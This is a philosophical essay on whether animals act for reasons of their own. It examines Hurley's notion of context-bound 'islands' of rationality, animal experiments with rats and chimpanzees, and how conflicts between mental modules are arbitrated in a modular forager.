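This removes one motive for thinking that reasons for action require concepts, but it does not show that they can exist without them. For that, Hurley separates two ideas that people run together when they talk of "having a reason". One is that the reason makes the action appropriate from the agent's own perspective. The other is that the agent can draw general inferences from it. We can set out her argument for keeping these apart as follows:

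1. A reason for action is the agent's own if the action depends on the agent's aims and information together, and the agent could have made a mistake.
2. An agent can satisfy both conditions within one kind of situation.
3. To do so, it need not be able to combine its information with whatever else it knows.
4. Therefore an agent can have reasons of its own without inferential promiscuity.

The two conditions come from Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. Davidson thought that only creatures with concepts, who interpret one another's minds, could satisfy them. Hurley drops that restriction but still requires some generality, because she finds it implausible that a creature could act for a reason in one case and be unable to generalise it at all. Some readers might prefer to say that a creature with this limited generality has rudimentary concepts, which Hurley regards as a different way of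 stating her view.

Other philosophers would reject the first premise because they think that acting in light of a reason requires the ability to reflect on it, which takes language. *Practical Animal Reasoning* (Niederl 2021) describes Hans-Johann Glock's reply that a creature could not develop the capacity to reflect on its reasons unless it already had some. This is a good answer to the demand for reflection, but it doesn't show how much a creature must be able to do before it has any reasons to reflect on.

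### Aims and information in rats

Hurley calls the first condition *holism*, which means that what an agent does depends on its aims and its information together. Glock's account of action includes a similar condition. Niederl illustrates it with the leopard frog, which supposedly snaps at any black spot in view whether or not it is hungry, whereas a pig looks for a puddle of mud only if it wants to bathe. An agent that meets the holism condition can try another means to an end when one fails, or use a familiar means for a new end. This recombination is coarse. For example, a monkey might use the fact that A dominates C for many purposes but be unable to apply the same pattern of inference to trees.

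Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed a way to test for holism in the laboratory. They hold that an action is intentional only if it results from a desire for some outcome and a belief that the action will bring it about. Experimenters can therefore change what the action leads to, or how much the animal wants the outcome, and see whether the behaviour changes.

Rats pass the test of information when they press levers, but not when they approach the place where food arrives. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a typical experiment in which a rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenters then deliver the food whether or not it presses. The rat responds by pressing less. But rats keep approaching the place where food arrives even on an *omission schedule*, where approaching causes the food to be withheld.

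Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected that failure on an omission schedule might still be compatible with belief. Chicks in one such experiment obtained food about 30% of the time, which might have been enough to sustain a belief that approaching the food bowl worked. In reply, Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, cite a pigeon that had learned to peck at a visual signal for food. Once pecking cancelled the food, the signal stopped predicting it and the pecking died out. The food then returned, and the bird started pecking again. It went through two full cycles in 40 trials. The bird resumed pecking because not pecking had brought food, which a belief about the effect of pecking cannot explain.

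The results for desire are more surprising. If sugar becomes associated with nausea, rats immediately approach it less, but they press a lever for it less only after they have tasted it again. Lever pressing does, however, respond to a change in what it achieves, while approach does not. Hurley remarks that the two kinds of behaviour seem to draw on different stores of knowledge.

Sensitivity to value is therefore not enough to show that an action is intentional. In *Reconsolidation of a well-learned instrumental memory*, rats given a drug still responded to changes in the value of a reward but seemed less sensitive to whether their actions produced it. A conditioned tendency to approach might explain why they still responded to value. *Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways differentially contribute to goal-directed behaviors in the rat* describes experiments that test each rat for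 both kinds of sensitivity, using rats that learn to push either a lever or a tilting device.

A failed test can mislead too. Heyes and Dickinson point out that a change from hunger to thirst does not affect what rats will work for unless they have already consumed the rewards while thirsty. An experimenter who did not know this might wrongly conclude that the rats had no desires. Even so, Heyes and Dickinson insist on testing animals in unnatural situations, because evolution can make behaviour look rational in natural situations regardless of what produces it.

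The rats are good evidence for Hurley's claim that holism can be local. A rat that no longer likes sugar but still presses a lever for it has information that guides one of its activities but not another. It would be odd to conclude that the rat never presses a lever for a reason, but also odd to say that sugar's being nice is still a good reason from the whole rat's point of view while the rat is avoiding the place where sugar arrives.

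### How an animal could make a mistake

Hurley's second condition is that pursuing one aim badly must differ from pursuing another aim well. Otherwise we could describe anything the forager did as a success at something, and there would be no point in saying it was trying to reach safety.

Hurley begins with a thermostat. It turns the heating on or off depending on both its target and the current temperature, so it satisfies a simple form of holism. If it hangs above a lamp, it might keep the room at 17 degrees when the dial is at 20. We could say that it has failed to keep the room at 20 degrees, or that it has succeeded in keeping the air above the lamp at 20. Its dispositions to switch on and off fit both descriptions. Hurley concludes that a system can be holistic without being able to make mistakes.

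A more complex control system can predict feedback as well as respond to it. When someone reaches for a cup, feedback from the arm arrives too slowly to guide every part of the movement. A *forward model* learns to predict this feedback, so the system can make adjustments before the feedback arrives. If the system can also run such predictions without moving, it can compare the likely results of several actions and plan. It may also have to trade off several elements of its target, and one control system may set the goals of another.

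A forward model can be wrong, for example by predicting that the hand will reach the cup when it will stop short. The system can then return to real feedback and retune the model. Hurley regards this as a local technical glitch, not yet a mistake by the person or animal. Adding more mechanisms of this kind might only produce more complicated dispositions, with more local glitches.

Hurley looks outside the system to explain how it can make errors as a whole, and not only local ones. Following Ruth Millikan, she holds that the evolutionary histories of living things give their activities functions. A system with a function can fail to do what it is supposed to do. Acting for a reason requires the ability to make a certain sort of mistake, and Hurley is "inclined to say" that an animal has this ability if its control is sufficiently complex and flexible and it has the right kind of evolved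 function. She thinks the animal's reasons are its own, even though they depend partly on its history and surroundings.

Hurley admits that she has no decisive argument against someone who denies this, but she replies that having concepts would not help. If a person makes transitive inferences about social rank but fails to make one about trees, they may have made a mistake in following the rule of transitivity, or they may have correctly followed a "stransitivity" rule that applies only to social matters. Saul Kripke's discussion of rule-following raised this kind of puzzle about people who have both concepts and language. Hurley argues that if external facts are needed to settle which rule a person is following, we cannot object to animal reasons on the grounds that they also depend on external facts.

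The comparison with people works against a critic who thinks that concepts explain how mistakes are possible, but it does not establish that animals make mistakes. In a modular animal, the parts have evolved functions too. The forager's predator module has the function of detecting predators, so it makes an error when a falling leaf sets it off. Hurley does not resolve why this should also be a mistake by the forager.

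Holism may provide part of the answer. If the forager's hunger, its memory of the bush and its distance from the burrow could all have changed what it did, the dash was the forager's way of pursuing safety, and it can be the wrong way. If only the dark shape made a difference, the error seems to belong only to the module. But there may be more to an aim than its role in control. Paglieri and Castelfranchi (2008) criticise Hurley's later model of social cognition for treating goals only as targets of a control system and neglecting their role in evaluation and motivation. A similar complaint applies here, because we might expect safety to matter to an animal that makes a mistake in seeking it, in a way that a target temperature does not matter to a thermostat.

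### Whether the parts must mirror the reasons

In Hurley's view, descriptions of an agent's reasons can be true even if they do not map neatly onto the mechanisms that make them true. Suppose the forager runs because a hawk is overhead and it wants to be safe. She thinks this can be literally true even if its brain has no separate parts that represent the hawk and the aim of being safe and interact to produce the running. She says that if the brain turned out to be a "reliable but interpretatively inscrutable bowl of spaghetti", this would not threaten rationality.

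Hurley makes the same claim about people as about animals. Complex systems often show patterns that do not resemble what happens inside them. For example, a smooth change in the parts can produce a sudden change in overall behaviour. She thinks the two levels of description serve different purposes and do not compete.

If Hurley is right, finding modules inside the forager is not enough to show that it lacks reasons. The argument from generality relies on what modules cannot do, while Hurley would ask what the animal can do. She also thinks that a horizontally modular mind suits rationality better than a vertically modular one. A vertically modular mind has separate stages for perception, thought and action, with reasoning in the middle. A horizontally modular mind has systems that each run from perception through to action, like the forager's three modules. In Hurley's view, rationality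 does not need a separate central stage.

Architecture can still be evidence of whether an animal's behaviour is holistic. If no signal from the food module reaches the predator module, and nothing further along compares their outputs, then hunger cannot delay the forager's flight when the shadow appears. We would know from the wiring that its flight was not holistic in this respect. So on Hurley's view, modules matter because they enable or limit what the whole animal can do.

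### Sheba, the candies and the numerals

Hurley illustrates a context-bound reason with Sarah Boysen's work with a chimpanzee called Sheba. Sheba pointed to one of two dishes of candy. Another chimpanzee got the candy in that dish and Sheba got the candy in the other, so she did best by pointing to the smaller amount. Boysen and Berntson (1995), in *Responses to quantity*, tested two chimpanzees in this way with one to six candies in each dish. Both preferred to point to the larger amount and so received the smaller.

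Boysen and Hallberg report in *Primate Numerical Competence* that making the difference larger did not help. The second chimpanzee did no better than the first, even though it had watched 24 sessions in which its partner's choices brought it the larger share. The experimenters then tested five chimpanzees individually for 20 sessions of 16 trials each. The animals made the better choice on only 26% to 31% of trials, well below the 50% expected from random pointing. Boysen, Berntson and Hannan found the same pattern in a version where the chimpanzee simply received whichever amount it had not selected.

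Sheba and the others had already learned to use numerals. When the experimenters replaced the candies with numerals that stood for the amounts, the chimpanzees chose the smaller numeral from the first trial onward. When the experimenters brought the candies back, the chimpanzees again chose the larger amount. Hurley suggests that the symbols made a reason available to Sheba that was not available when she was looking at candy.

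A rival explanation is that Sheba understood the rule throughout but could not stop herself from pointing at the larger pile. If so, she had the reason in both situations but failed to act on it in one, which would make this a case of weak self-control rather than a context-bound reason. Boysen and Berntson's explanation is closer to this one, since they say that the candies interfere with performance and that symbols override the interference.

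Two further experiments bear on the choice between these explanations. The first replaced the candy on display with gravel but kept candy as the reward. Some animals improved a little, but the group as a whole did not improve significantly. Appetite for the objects on display therefore cannot be the full explanation, though a tendency to reach for whatever looks like more could be. The second experiment, reported in *Overcoming response bias using symbolic representations of number by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* (Boysen, Mukobi and Berntson, 1999), offered a choice between a numeral and a pile of candies. Hurley argues that if the problem were a lack of inhibition, the candies should have been especially hard to resist next to a mere symbol. Yet the chimpanzees did about as well with the mixed pairs as with two numerals.

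Three of the five animals produced that result. The other two performed at chance, one with a bias towards candies and the other towards numerals. Hurley also acknowledges that later work with mixed pairs gave different results. Boysen's chimpanzees still chose the larger amount of food after 400 trials, but some chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans solved the task with food in Vlamings's (2006) experiments, so the failure is not a fixed limit on what apes can do.

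It is also unclear how narrow Sheba's island is. *Counting in Chimpanzees* (Boysen 1993) describes a task in which Sheba visited three places, two of which might hold oranges, and then pointed to the numeral for the total. She succeeded from the first trial, and also when numerals replaced the oranges. She could evidently use numerals beyond the task in which she had learned them. Symbols helped chimpanzees with other abstract tasks too. David Premack trained chimpanzees at length before they showed some ability to match a pair of identical objects with another identical pair. Chimpanzees that Boysen's group had taught to use tokens for "same" and "different" matched such pairs without further training.

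Training can also lead animals to make the inference that Hurley's monkey makes only about rank when they choose between objects. In *Processing of Ordinality and Transitivity by Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, Boysen, Berntson and colleagues (1993) taught three chimpanzees to choose box B over box A, C over B, D over C and E over D. B and D had each been the right choice in one pair and the wrong choice in another. When offered B and D together for the first time, all three chimpanzees chose D. But when the experimenters used the numerals 1 to 5, only one of the chimpanzees reliably chose 4 over 2.

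Hurley knew that primates could make such inferences about objects after intensive training, whereas monkeys seem to make them about one another from a young age. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argue that there is a profound discontinuity between human and non-human minds. Hurley could accept a large difference in general reasoning, since she claims that animals can act for reasons without reasoning as generally as humans do.

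### What chimpanzees do with what others have seen

Hurley finds another possible island in how chimpanzees respond to what others know. In one experiment, a person hides food in one of two boxes while a second person, the communicator, watches. The chimpanzee cannot see which box holds the food, but it learns to choose the one the communicator indicates. On the crucial trials, the communicator leaves and the chimpanzee sees the boxes change places. The communicator then returns and indicates the wrong box. Children over five usually choose the other box, but children under four usually do not. The chimpanzees continued to follow the communicator.

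Chimpanzees did much better when competing with each other. A subordinate chimpanzee watched food being hidden and could also see whether a dominant chimpanzee was watching. Subordinates went for the food more often when the dominant had not seen it hidden or had not seen it moved. They also got more food when a new dominant replaced the one that had watched.

Josep Call suggested to Hurley that the difference might be between cooperation and competition. Chimpanzees naturally compete over food, so perhaps they can act on what others have seen only when competing. Hurley connects this with the theory that we understand others by *simulation*, using our own capacities for action to work out what someone else will do. If a chimpanzee can compete for food but has little ability to cooperate over it, it may be able to simulate a competitor but not a helper. We should then expect the reasons it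 gets from simulation to be context-bound.

Hurley notes a simpler explanation of the competitive result. The subordinate may have learned that there is no point in trying when a particular rival was present during the hiding. It would then not be thinking about what the rival saw, but the rival's presence could still be its reason for staying away.

Later research has made the contrast between competition and cooperation less convincing. Kaminski, Call and Tomasello (2008), in *Chimpanzees know what others know, but not what they believe*, found that chimpanzees in a competitive game took account of whether a rival had seen food being hidden. Competition was evidently not enough to make them take account of a rival's false belief as well. Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016), in *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*, tracked where apes looked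 as they watched films of a person searching for something that had moved while the person was away. The apes tended to look first at the place where the person would wrongly expect it to be.

Buttelmann and colleagues (2017) then reported that apes distinguished true from false beliefs in a task where they could help someone open a box. This result is hard to reconcile with the suggestion that apes use such information only when competing. What they can do with information about others still seems to vary from task to task, but it does not divide into competitive and cooperative tasks in the way Hurley thought it might. She offered that idea as speculation, and her argument requires only that some such pattern be possible.

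### Cards and cheaters

People also seem to reason better in some situations than in others that look logically equivalent. Peter Wason showed people four cards marked D, F, 3 and 7 and asked which they must turn over to test the rule "if a card has D on one side, it has 3 on the other". The answer is D and 7, because only a card with D on one side and something other than 3 on the other would break the rule. Hurley reports that 90–95% of people, including people trained in logic, choose either D alone or D and 3.

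Leda Cosmides and John Tooby found that people do much better when the rule says that anyone who takes a benefit must meet a requirement. If the rule is that people who drink beer must be over 18, most of us see at once that we should check the beer drinker's age and the 16-year-old's drink. Cosmides and Tooby proposed that the mind has specialised mechanisms for detecting cheaters. In support of this, people give a logically incorrect answer when the rule is reversed to say that anyone who meets the requirement gets the benefit.

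Critics doubt that the tasks are equivalent. Jerry Fodor argued that in the card task people have to work out whether a rule is true, while in the drinking task they take the rule for granted and look for who is breaking it. In *Relevance theory explains the selection task*, Sperber, Cara and Girotto (1995) improved people's performance without social contracts by changing what the rule and its context made relevant. Oaksford and Chater (1994) argued that choosing D and 3 can be a sensible way to look for evidence when the features are rare. If any of these explanations is right, people might detect cheaters without a specialised system, and their wrong answers with letters might not always be failures of reasoning.

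Hurley's argument requires less than Cosmides and Tooby's does. A woman who checks the 16-year-old's glass is acting for her own reason even if she would get the card task with letters wrong. But the example does not show that a creature could have reasons without any general abilities. As Hurley says, language gives us evidence that people have such abilities even when they do not use them. People who fail the card task can usually follow an explanation of the answer, whereas a monkey that cannot compare trees may have no comparable ability.

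### Whether talk of reasons is the right tool

Two philosophers of biology published commentaries with Hurley's 2003 paper. Sterelny, in *Charting control-space*, agrees with her that many animals are neither full-scale reasoners nor bundles of habits, and that the range in between is worth mapping. He doubts that *folk psychology*, our everyday way of explaining people by their beliefs, desires and reasons, is a good tool for this. If its main purposes are to help us understand one another, coordinate our actions and assign responsibility, they do not arise with animals. And if it does not describe the mechanisms of the human mind accurately, there is little reason to expect it to describe those of other species.

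Hurley answers that people have lived and worked with animals for most of history, and that many have coordinated with animals more often than with people from distant cultures. Interpreting an animal can be useful even if the animal does not interpret us. She also thinks we want to make sense of others even when doing so has no practical use. For example, we want to understand people in the distant past, and nobody thinks this interest needs a practical justification.

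These replies explain why we might want to describe animals in terms of reasons, but Sterelny also doubts that the description will fit. The experiments with rats provide some evidence on each side. The distinction between belief and desire led researchers to separate lever pressing from approach, which look much alike to a casual observer. But folk psychology would not lead anyone to expect a rat that already avoids sugar to keep working for it until it tastes the sugar again. Sterelny's general position is less hostile to folk psychology than his commentary may suggest. *Some Questions from the Not-So-Hostile World*, a discussion of his wider work, says he gives a qualified and partial defence of the idea that folk psychology identifies some basic features of how human minds are organised.

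Philosophers disagree about whether words such as "belief" and "reason" are meant to refer to parts of the mind's causal organisation. In *Folk Psychology Under Stress*, Godfrey-Smith (2003) points out that Hurley's framework has a complicated relationship to this debate. If the words are meant to refer to inner causes, modular architecture could prove that they don't apply to an animal, but if they are only a way of interpreting behaviour, they may seem to apply too easily.

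Hurley rejects this choice. She thinks facts about reasons are real even though they depend partly on how our concepts apply to behaviour, as many respectable facts do. She also thinks real facts about a mind can include the agent's relations to its surroundings, so they need not lie inside the head. Godfrey-Smith's *Folk Psychology as a Model* discusses a different possibility, based on how scientists build models, which are hypothetical structures that help us understand actual systems. On this view, whether the forager has reasons would depend partly on how closely it resembles the model, and in what respects. Some resemblances might hold only while it was feeding, or only while it was looking for shelter. That would suit Hurley's islands quite well, although she makes the stronger claim that the reasons are really there.

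### Whose islands are they?

Hurley's conditions specify when behaviour counts as acting for a reason, but not how many agents there are. Suppose that each of the forager's modules is itself flexible. The food module combines its own aims with its own information, tries different means, and has an evolved function that it can fail to perform. The same is true of the shelter module. On Hurley's conditions, why should we say that one animal has reasons on two islands rather than that two simple agents share a body?

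Hurley's account of perception gives one answer. When an animal turns its head to the right, it expects a stationary object to swing left in its visual field. If the object stays in the same place in the field, the animal sees it as moving. The animal therefore keeps track of how its movements affect what it perceives. Hurley thinks this gives it a single perspective, even if it has no general concept of itself. *Hurley’s Transcendental Enactivism* emphasises that, in her view, perception and agency emerge together from a web of related capacities for controlling movement. The forager's modules all use the same eyes and legs, so when the shelter module turns the animal's head, the seeds and the hawk shift in view along with the burrow.

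This is a reason to think there is one perceiver, but it does not follow that there is one point of view on what to *do*. Two people steering the same boat could share a view of the harbour, and both see how it changed as the boat turned, but have different destinations. Hegarty (2025), in *Practically Rational Animals*, argues for a richer kind of unity in some animals. He thinks an animal is likely to be self-conscious if its practical reasoning includes its own innovations. But this would not show that an animal had such unity if each of its modules had a fixed repertoire.

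Hurley says that language links the islands in human beings. Animals without language might have simpler links. If hunger makes the forager slower to run from a distant hawk, its feeding and its fleeing are not completely separate, even though it cannot use what it knows about hawks to draw conclusions about seeds. Hurley's account of complex control allows for such trade-offs, and for tangled control with no consistent hierarchy. She does not say how much trading off a single agent requires, or whether its choices must also cohere over time, as they must on Nicholas Shea's stricter view. An animal with no links at all between its islands could feed for one good reason and then flee for another, and meeting Hurley's two conditions would not show that both reasons belonged to the same agent.

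## What happens to an agent's reasons when its modules disagree?

An animal that feeds by day and looks for shelter at dusk may never have to choose between the two. But if it sees a hawk while feeding, it must choose, because it cannot keep eating and also run for cover. According to the argument from conflict, whichever module determines what the animal does, the consideration behind that module's output is not the animal's own reason, because the animal has no single point of view that takes in both the food and the hawk.

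### Contradiction, competition and self-defeat

Modules can disagree in at least three ways. One is *contradiction*, where two modules represent the same thing in incompatible ways, so at least one of them is wrong. Suppose the forager also has a module that recognises harmless birds. It registers the shape overhead as a crow, while the predator module registers it as a hawk.

*Competition* occurs when modules send incompatible commands to one body. Modules with separate domains may never contradict each other, because they represent different things, but they still compete. For example, one module can represent seeds on the ground while another represents a hawk in the sky. Both can be correct, yet they send the legs incompatible commands.

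*Self-defeat* occurs when pursuing one goal undoes what pursuing another achieved. In the morning, the food module might have the forager carry seeds into its burrow. In the afternoon, the shelter module might have it clear the burrow of debris, including the seeds. The forager has wasted its day, even though the two modules never contradict each other and never compete, because they are active at different times.

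These problems have different remedies. To resolve a contradiction, an animal has to compare the two representations and either discount one or compromise between them, as ants seem to do when two cues disagree about the way home. To settle a competition, it only has to let one command through. To avoid self-defeat, it has to keep the balance among its goals fairly steady for hours or days. An animal that settles competitions quickly and well might therefore still have goals that undo each other.

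### What the argument from conflict assumes

On this argument, a whole agent must bring its aims and information to bear together. The argument also assumes that when modules conflict, one of them takes over the body without anything having weighed its output against the others'. Carol Rovane's work on agency is one source for the premise about points of view. She identifies agents by their rational points of view, which Roelofs describes in *Rational Agency without Self-Knowledge* as sets of considerations that an agent is committed to harmonising. The idea of modules competing for control comes from Minsky and robotics.

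One reply is that people often have conflicting reasons. If someone has promised to have lunch with a friend and a neighbour then needs a lift to hospital, we still take both reasons to be theirs. The conflict even seems to require a single point of view. If one person had made the promise and another had the sick neighbour, their reasons would not conflict.

A defender of the argument can answer that the person in this example knows about both the promise and the neighbour and decides between them, whereas the forager's predator module just wins. That is fair, but then the threat to the forager's reasons comes from the claim that the winning output takes control without the agent bringing its aims and information together, not from the conflict itself. That claim is about how a particular agent settles its conflicts, and it doesn't follow from its modules having separate tasks.

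A reason that loses to another can still influence what an agent does. The person who drives to the hospital will probably phone the friend to apologise. If the forager goes back to the seeds once the hawk has gone, that is only weak evidence of such influence, because the food module might simply regain control when the predator module becomes quiet. It would be stronger evidence if the forager, faced with two equally safe bushes, ran to the one with seeds under it, because the seeds would then have affected how it escaped, even though escaping took priority over eating.

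### Coherence as a condition of having attitudes

Some philosophers think that a creature whose states conflicted too much would have no beliefs or desires at all. Donald Davidson argued that we can work out what someone believes and wants only if we find them largely consistent. If a man seems to want to stay dry and to believe his umbrella would keep him dry, but regularly leaves it at home when it rains, we start to doubt that we have understood what he wants. Davidson accepted that people can be irrational, but only if most of their attitudes fit together.

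In Dennett's version, the *intentional stance*, we predict what a system will do by assuming that it has the beliefs and goals it ought to have in its situation and acts rationally on them. For Dennett, if this strategy reliably succeeds, the system really is a believer. So having attitudes requires coherence. If an animal gathered seeds and threw them out again every day, the strategy would often fail, and there would be little basis for saying that it wanted to store food.

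Shea (2025), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, points out that realist theories of representation do not guarantee coherence as instrumentalist theories do. *Instrumentalists* hold that having representations means displaying a certain pattern in behaviour, so they cannot attribute goals to a system unless its behaviour is coherent. *Realists* hold that representations are real internal states that take part in computations. A realist can say that one state in the forager represents the hawk and another represents the seeds because of the job each state does, whether or not the two states work together.

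Shea concludes that realists should add coherence to their conditions on agency. In Shea's example, a man at a buffet wants to eat and also wants his friends to think well of him, so he needs to weigh food against status in a relatively consistent way. If he gives up some status for food at one moment and some food for status a few minutes later, he may undermine himself and end the evening both hungry and embarrassed, however cleverly he worked out what to do at each moment.

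For Shea, this *unity of purpose* is a matter of degree. A system can be more of an agent by having more sophisticated ways of pursuing its goals or of keeping them consistent. The need for consistency grows with the number and complexity of the goals. A creature that only ever sought food could hardly undermine itself, but human beings pursue many things at once and are normally quite incoherent.

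If Shea is right that some conflict and even some self-defeat are compatible with being an agent, the argument from conflict looks weaker. Its conclusion is that a modular agent whose modules conflict has *no* point of view of its own. To support that, a critic would have to show that the forager's coherence falls below some minimum, which Shea does not set.

Shea writes mainly about AI systems, but notes that biologists also assume some unity of purpose when they explain an organism's evolved traits as if the organism were a rational agent. One difficult case is an animal that behaves coherently only because its surroundings never put its goals in conflict. An instrumentalist would probably credit it with unified purposes. On Shea's account, it would lack something characteristic of agents, because nothing inside it would keep its goals from undoing one another if its surroundings changed.

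### Ways of settling a competition

Engineers and neuroscientists have studied competition in some detail. Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999), in *The basal ganglia*, describe a *selection problem*, which arises whenever two or more systems compete to use a limited resource at the same time. Their example is an animal that, much like the forager, can feed, drink or escape, but only one at a time.

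The simplest solution is a fixed order of priority. Rodney Brooks built mobile robots from layers that each link sensing to movement, where higher layers can override lower ones but not the reverse. If the forager worked like this, with its predator module at the top, that module would override the others whenever it was active. This is fast, and it suits robots with few goals. But the right order becomes difficult to choose as a designer adds layers, and Redgrave and colleagues think that adult vertebrates are more flexible.

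The argument from conflict is also strongest when priority is fixed. The seeds could not count against running, no matter how hungry the animal was or how faint the shadow. It would be hard to say that the forager had any view about whether avoiding the danger was worth losing a meal.

In a second design, every module inhibits every other. The more active a module is, the more it suppresses the others, and the less they inhibit it in return. In this *winner-take-all* process, a small advantage grows until one module has control. The outcome depends on the activity of all the modules, so extreme hunger could delay the forager's flight. The system can therefore weigh the hawk against the seeds even though no part of it is dedicated to choosing.

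The drawback of mutual inhibition is that *n* modules require *n*(*n* − 1) connections. If each module instead sends one connection to a central selector and receives one back, there are only 2*n*. Both designs require six connections for three modules, but for ten modules mutual inhibition requires 90 and a central selector requires 20. A central selector can also change without disturbing the modules it selects among.

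A good selector must avoid *dithering*. Suppose an animal is slightly more hungry than thirsty. It eats a few mouthfuls, becomes slightly more thirsty than hungry, and walks to the stream. After a few sips it is hungrier again and walks back. Each choice is the best one at the time, but the animal spends most of the day walking. The usual remedy is persistence, a very simple way of getting some unity of purpose by giving extra support to whatever the animal is already doing.

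Designers also want losing systems not to interfere with the winning action, which *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia* lists among the requirements for effective selection. An animal that half runs and half pecks will neither escape nor eat. But this requirement is in tension with the idea that a losing reason should still have some influence on what the agent does. If the selector shuts out the food module completely, the seeds cannot lead the forager to prefer one safe bush to another.

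The tension can be resolved because selection can happen at several levels. Redgrave and colleagues distinguish choosing a general course of action, such as escape, from choosing the actions to achieve it and the muscle movements to carry them out. They also suggest that contextual information may strengthen or weaken particular commands. The seeds could therefore make one escape route more attractive without making the animal stop to peck on the way.

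### The basal ganglia as a proposed selector

Redgrave and colleagues propose that vertebrates have a central selector in the *basal ganglia*, a group of connected structures deep in the brain. The output neurons of the basal ganglia inhibit systems that control movement. In primates, these neurons fire about 60 times a second even at rest, so the inhibition is on by default. To select an action, the basal ganglia lift the inhibition for that action and keep it on for the others.

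*Making decisions in the dark basement of the brain*, by Humphries and Gurney, explains how a later computational model selects which brake to release. Each possible action has its own channel, and the activity in a channel represents the action's *salience*, or roughly how urgent it is. One pathway quietens the output neurons in a single channel, in proportion to that action's salience. Another excites the output neurons in all the channels. The brake comes off only where the quietening signal overcomes the general excitation. A feedback loop keeps this excitation from growing too much as more actions compete, since otherwise an animal with many options couldn't act.

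If the hawk comes closer, the new signal first increases excitation everywhere, which interrupts feeding, and then removes the inhibition on running. So the forager's hunger, the hawk's distance and the appeal of the forager's current activity could all affect the outcome.

Researchers injected rats with a drug that silenced the output neurons, which normally hold actions back. The rats then seemed unable to resist turning towards anything that touched their whiskers, and they bit it if they could. They did not get used to repeated touches. Their systems for turning and biting were intact, but they had lost much of their ability to restrain those systems when there was something better to do.

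Coizet and Ambroggi (2024), in *Subcortical Contribution to the Role of the Basal Ganglia in Action Selection*, report that scientists now widely accept some role for the basal ganglia in basic selection. Yoshida and Hikosaka (2025), in *Contribution of glutamatergic projections to neurons in the nonhuman primate substantia nigra*, found that output neurons in monkeys fire less to facilitate a movement and more to suppress one. They also found causal evidence that excitatory inputs to these neurons produce the suppression. But a signal to go or not go cannot be the full explanation. *Basal ganglia output dynamically controls skilled forelimb kinematics in real time* argues that such a signal is hard to reconcile with the continuous control that skilled movements need. Humphries and Gurney say that their model was flawed from the start and that its value lies in its usefulness.

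Selection can also break down. Prescott, Gonzalez and colleagues (2006), in *A robot model of the basal ganglia*, used a version of the model to control a robot. The robot selected actions effectively in a wide range of conditions, but its behaviour sometimes disintegrated when several options were highly salient, much as animals' behaviour does in situations of conflict. Someone who thinks agents need a unified point of view could say that the robot usually had one but lost it when the conflict was too intense.

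A more basic worry is that such a selector compares only the strengths of the signals. It need not represent hawks or seeds, so one could deny that it combines the animal's *information*. But the person who chooses between lunch and the hospital also has some brain mechanism that does not itself understand promises. It matters only whether the animal's action depends on the hawk, the seeds and its hunger together, which it can do even if no part of the animal represents all three.

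### Three modules and three places to go

The method of arbitration can make a large difference to what an animal does. Suppose the hawk is still some way off, and the forager has time to go to one of three places:

- A is a rich patch of seeds in the open.
- B is a poorer patch beside the burrow, under a tree where the hawk often perches.
- C is the thorn bush, which has no seeds but gives good cover from hawks and some cover from rain.

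The food module ranks the options in the order A, B, C. The shelter module ranks them B, C, A because rain is coming. The predator module ranks them C, A, B because the tree above the burrow is more dangerous than the open field.

If we treat each ranking as a vote, A beats B by two to one, because the food and predator modules both rank it higher. B beats C by two to one with the votes of the food and shelter modules, and C beats A by two to one with the votes of the shelter and predator modules. Each module's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered in the eighteenth century that elections can produce cycles like this.

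A forager that always moved to a place that beat its present one would walk from A to C, from C to B, and from B back to A. Comparing two places first and then comparing the winner with the third would not help. If the forager started with A and B, it would end up at C; if it started with B and C, at A; and if it started with C and A, at B. Where it went would depend on the order in which it happened to consider the places, and that order is not a reason to go to any of them.

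Counting positions in the rankings does not help, because each place comes first once, second once and third once. The forager needs to take account of *how much* better one place is than another. Suppose that each module produces scores:

| Module | A: open patch | B: patch by the burrow | C: thorn bush |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Shelter | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Predators | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Sum | 13 | 12 | 10 |

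If the forager adds the scores, it goes to A. It also goes to A if the single strongest score wins, since the food module's 10 is the highest number in the table. If avoiding predators always takes priority, it goes to C. These methods take different things into account even when they lead to the same place. Under the winner-take-all rule, the shelter and predator scores for A make no difference as long as neither exceeds 10.

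A fourth place makes the difference clearer. A hedge with a fair number of seeds and decent cover scores 7 for food, 5 for shelter and 5 for predators. Its total of 17 is easily the highest, but no module ranks it first, so a forager that followed only its strongest module would never go there. If the forager adds the scores and goes to the hedge, its choice can hardly be the output of one module. The argument from conflict assumes that one module's output determines the choice, so it does not apply to this case.

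### What makes the weights the agent's own?

With the original three places, a small change in the weights changes the forager's choice. If we double the shelter scores, the totals become 13, 18 and 14, and the forager goes to B. If we instead halve the food scores, the totals become 8, 9 and 10, and it goes to C.

Adding scores makes sense only if they are on a common scale. Redgrave and colleagues similarly say that a selector needs a "common currency" for comparing its competitors. Halving all the food module's scores changes neither its ranking of the places nor the relative sizes of the gaps between their scores. How much food matters compared with safety therefore depends on how the modules fit together in the whole animal, not on anything in the food module alone.

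But the weights might be in the animal without being its own. Redgrave and colleagues suggest that evolution has shaped the relative strengths for the species, and that learning adjusts them for each individual. This explains why the weights usually lead to sensible behaviour. It doesn't by itself make them the forager's own, but it doesn't count against this either. People's fondness for sugar also has an evolutionary history, and we still say the fondness is theirs.

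If an experimenter controlled the food weight with an electrode and sent the forager to A or C at will, the weight would seem to express the experimenter's purposes and not the animal's. If the experimenter set the weights once and then left the animal to live by them for years, it would be less clear whose purposes they expressed. So where the weights came from may matter less than how they work now.

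One promising suggestion is that the weights should respond to the condition of the whole animal. If shelter counts for more because the forager is cold and wet, or food counts for less because it has just eaten, the change makes sense from the forager's point of view. If random noise in its brain caused the same change, the forager would go somewhere else for no reason of its own. The weights can therefore change without undermining the animal's unity of purpose, as long as the changes are related to its needs.

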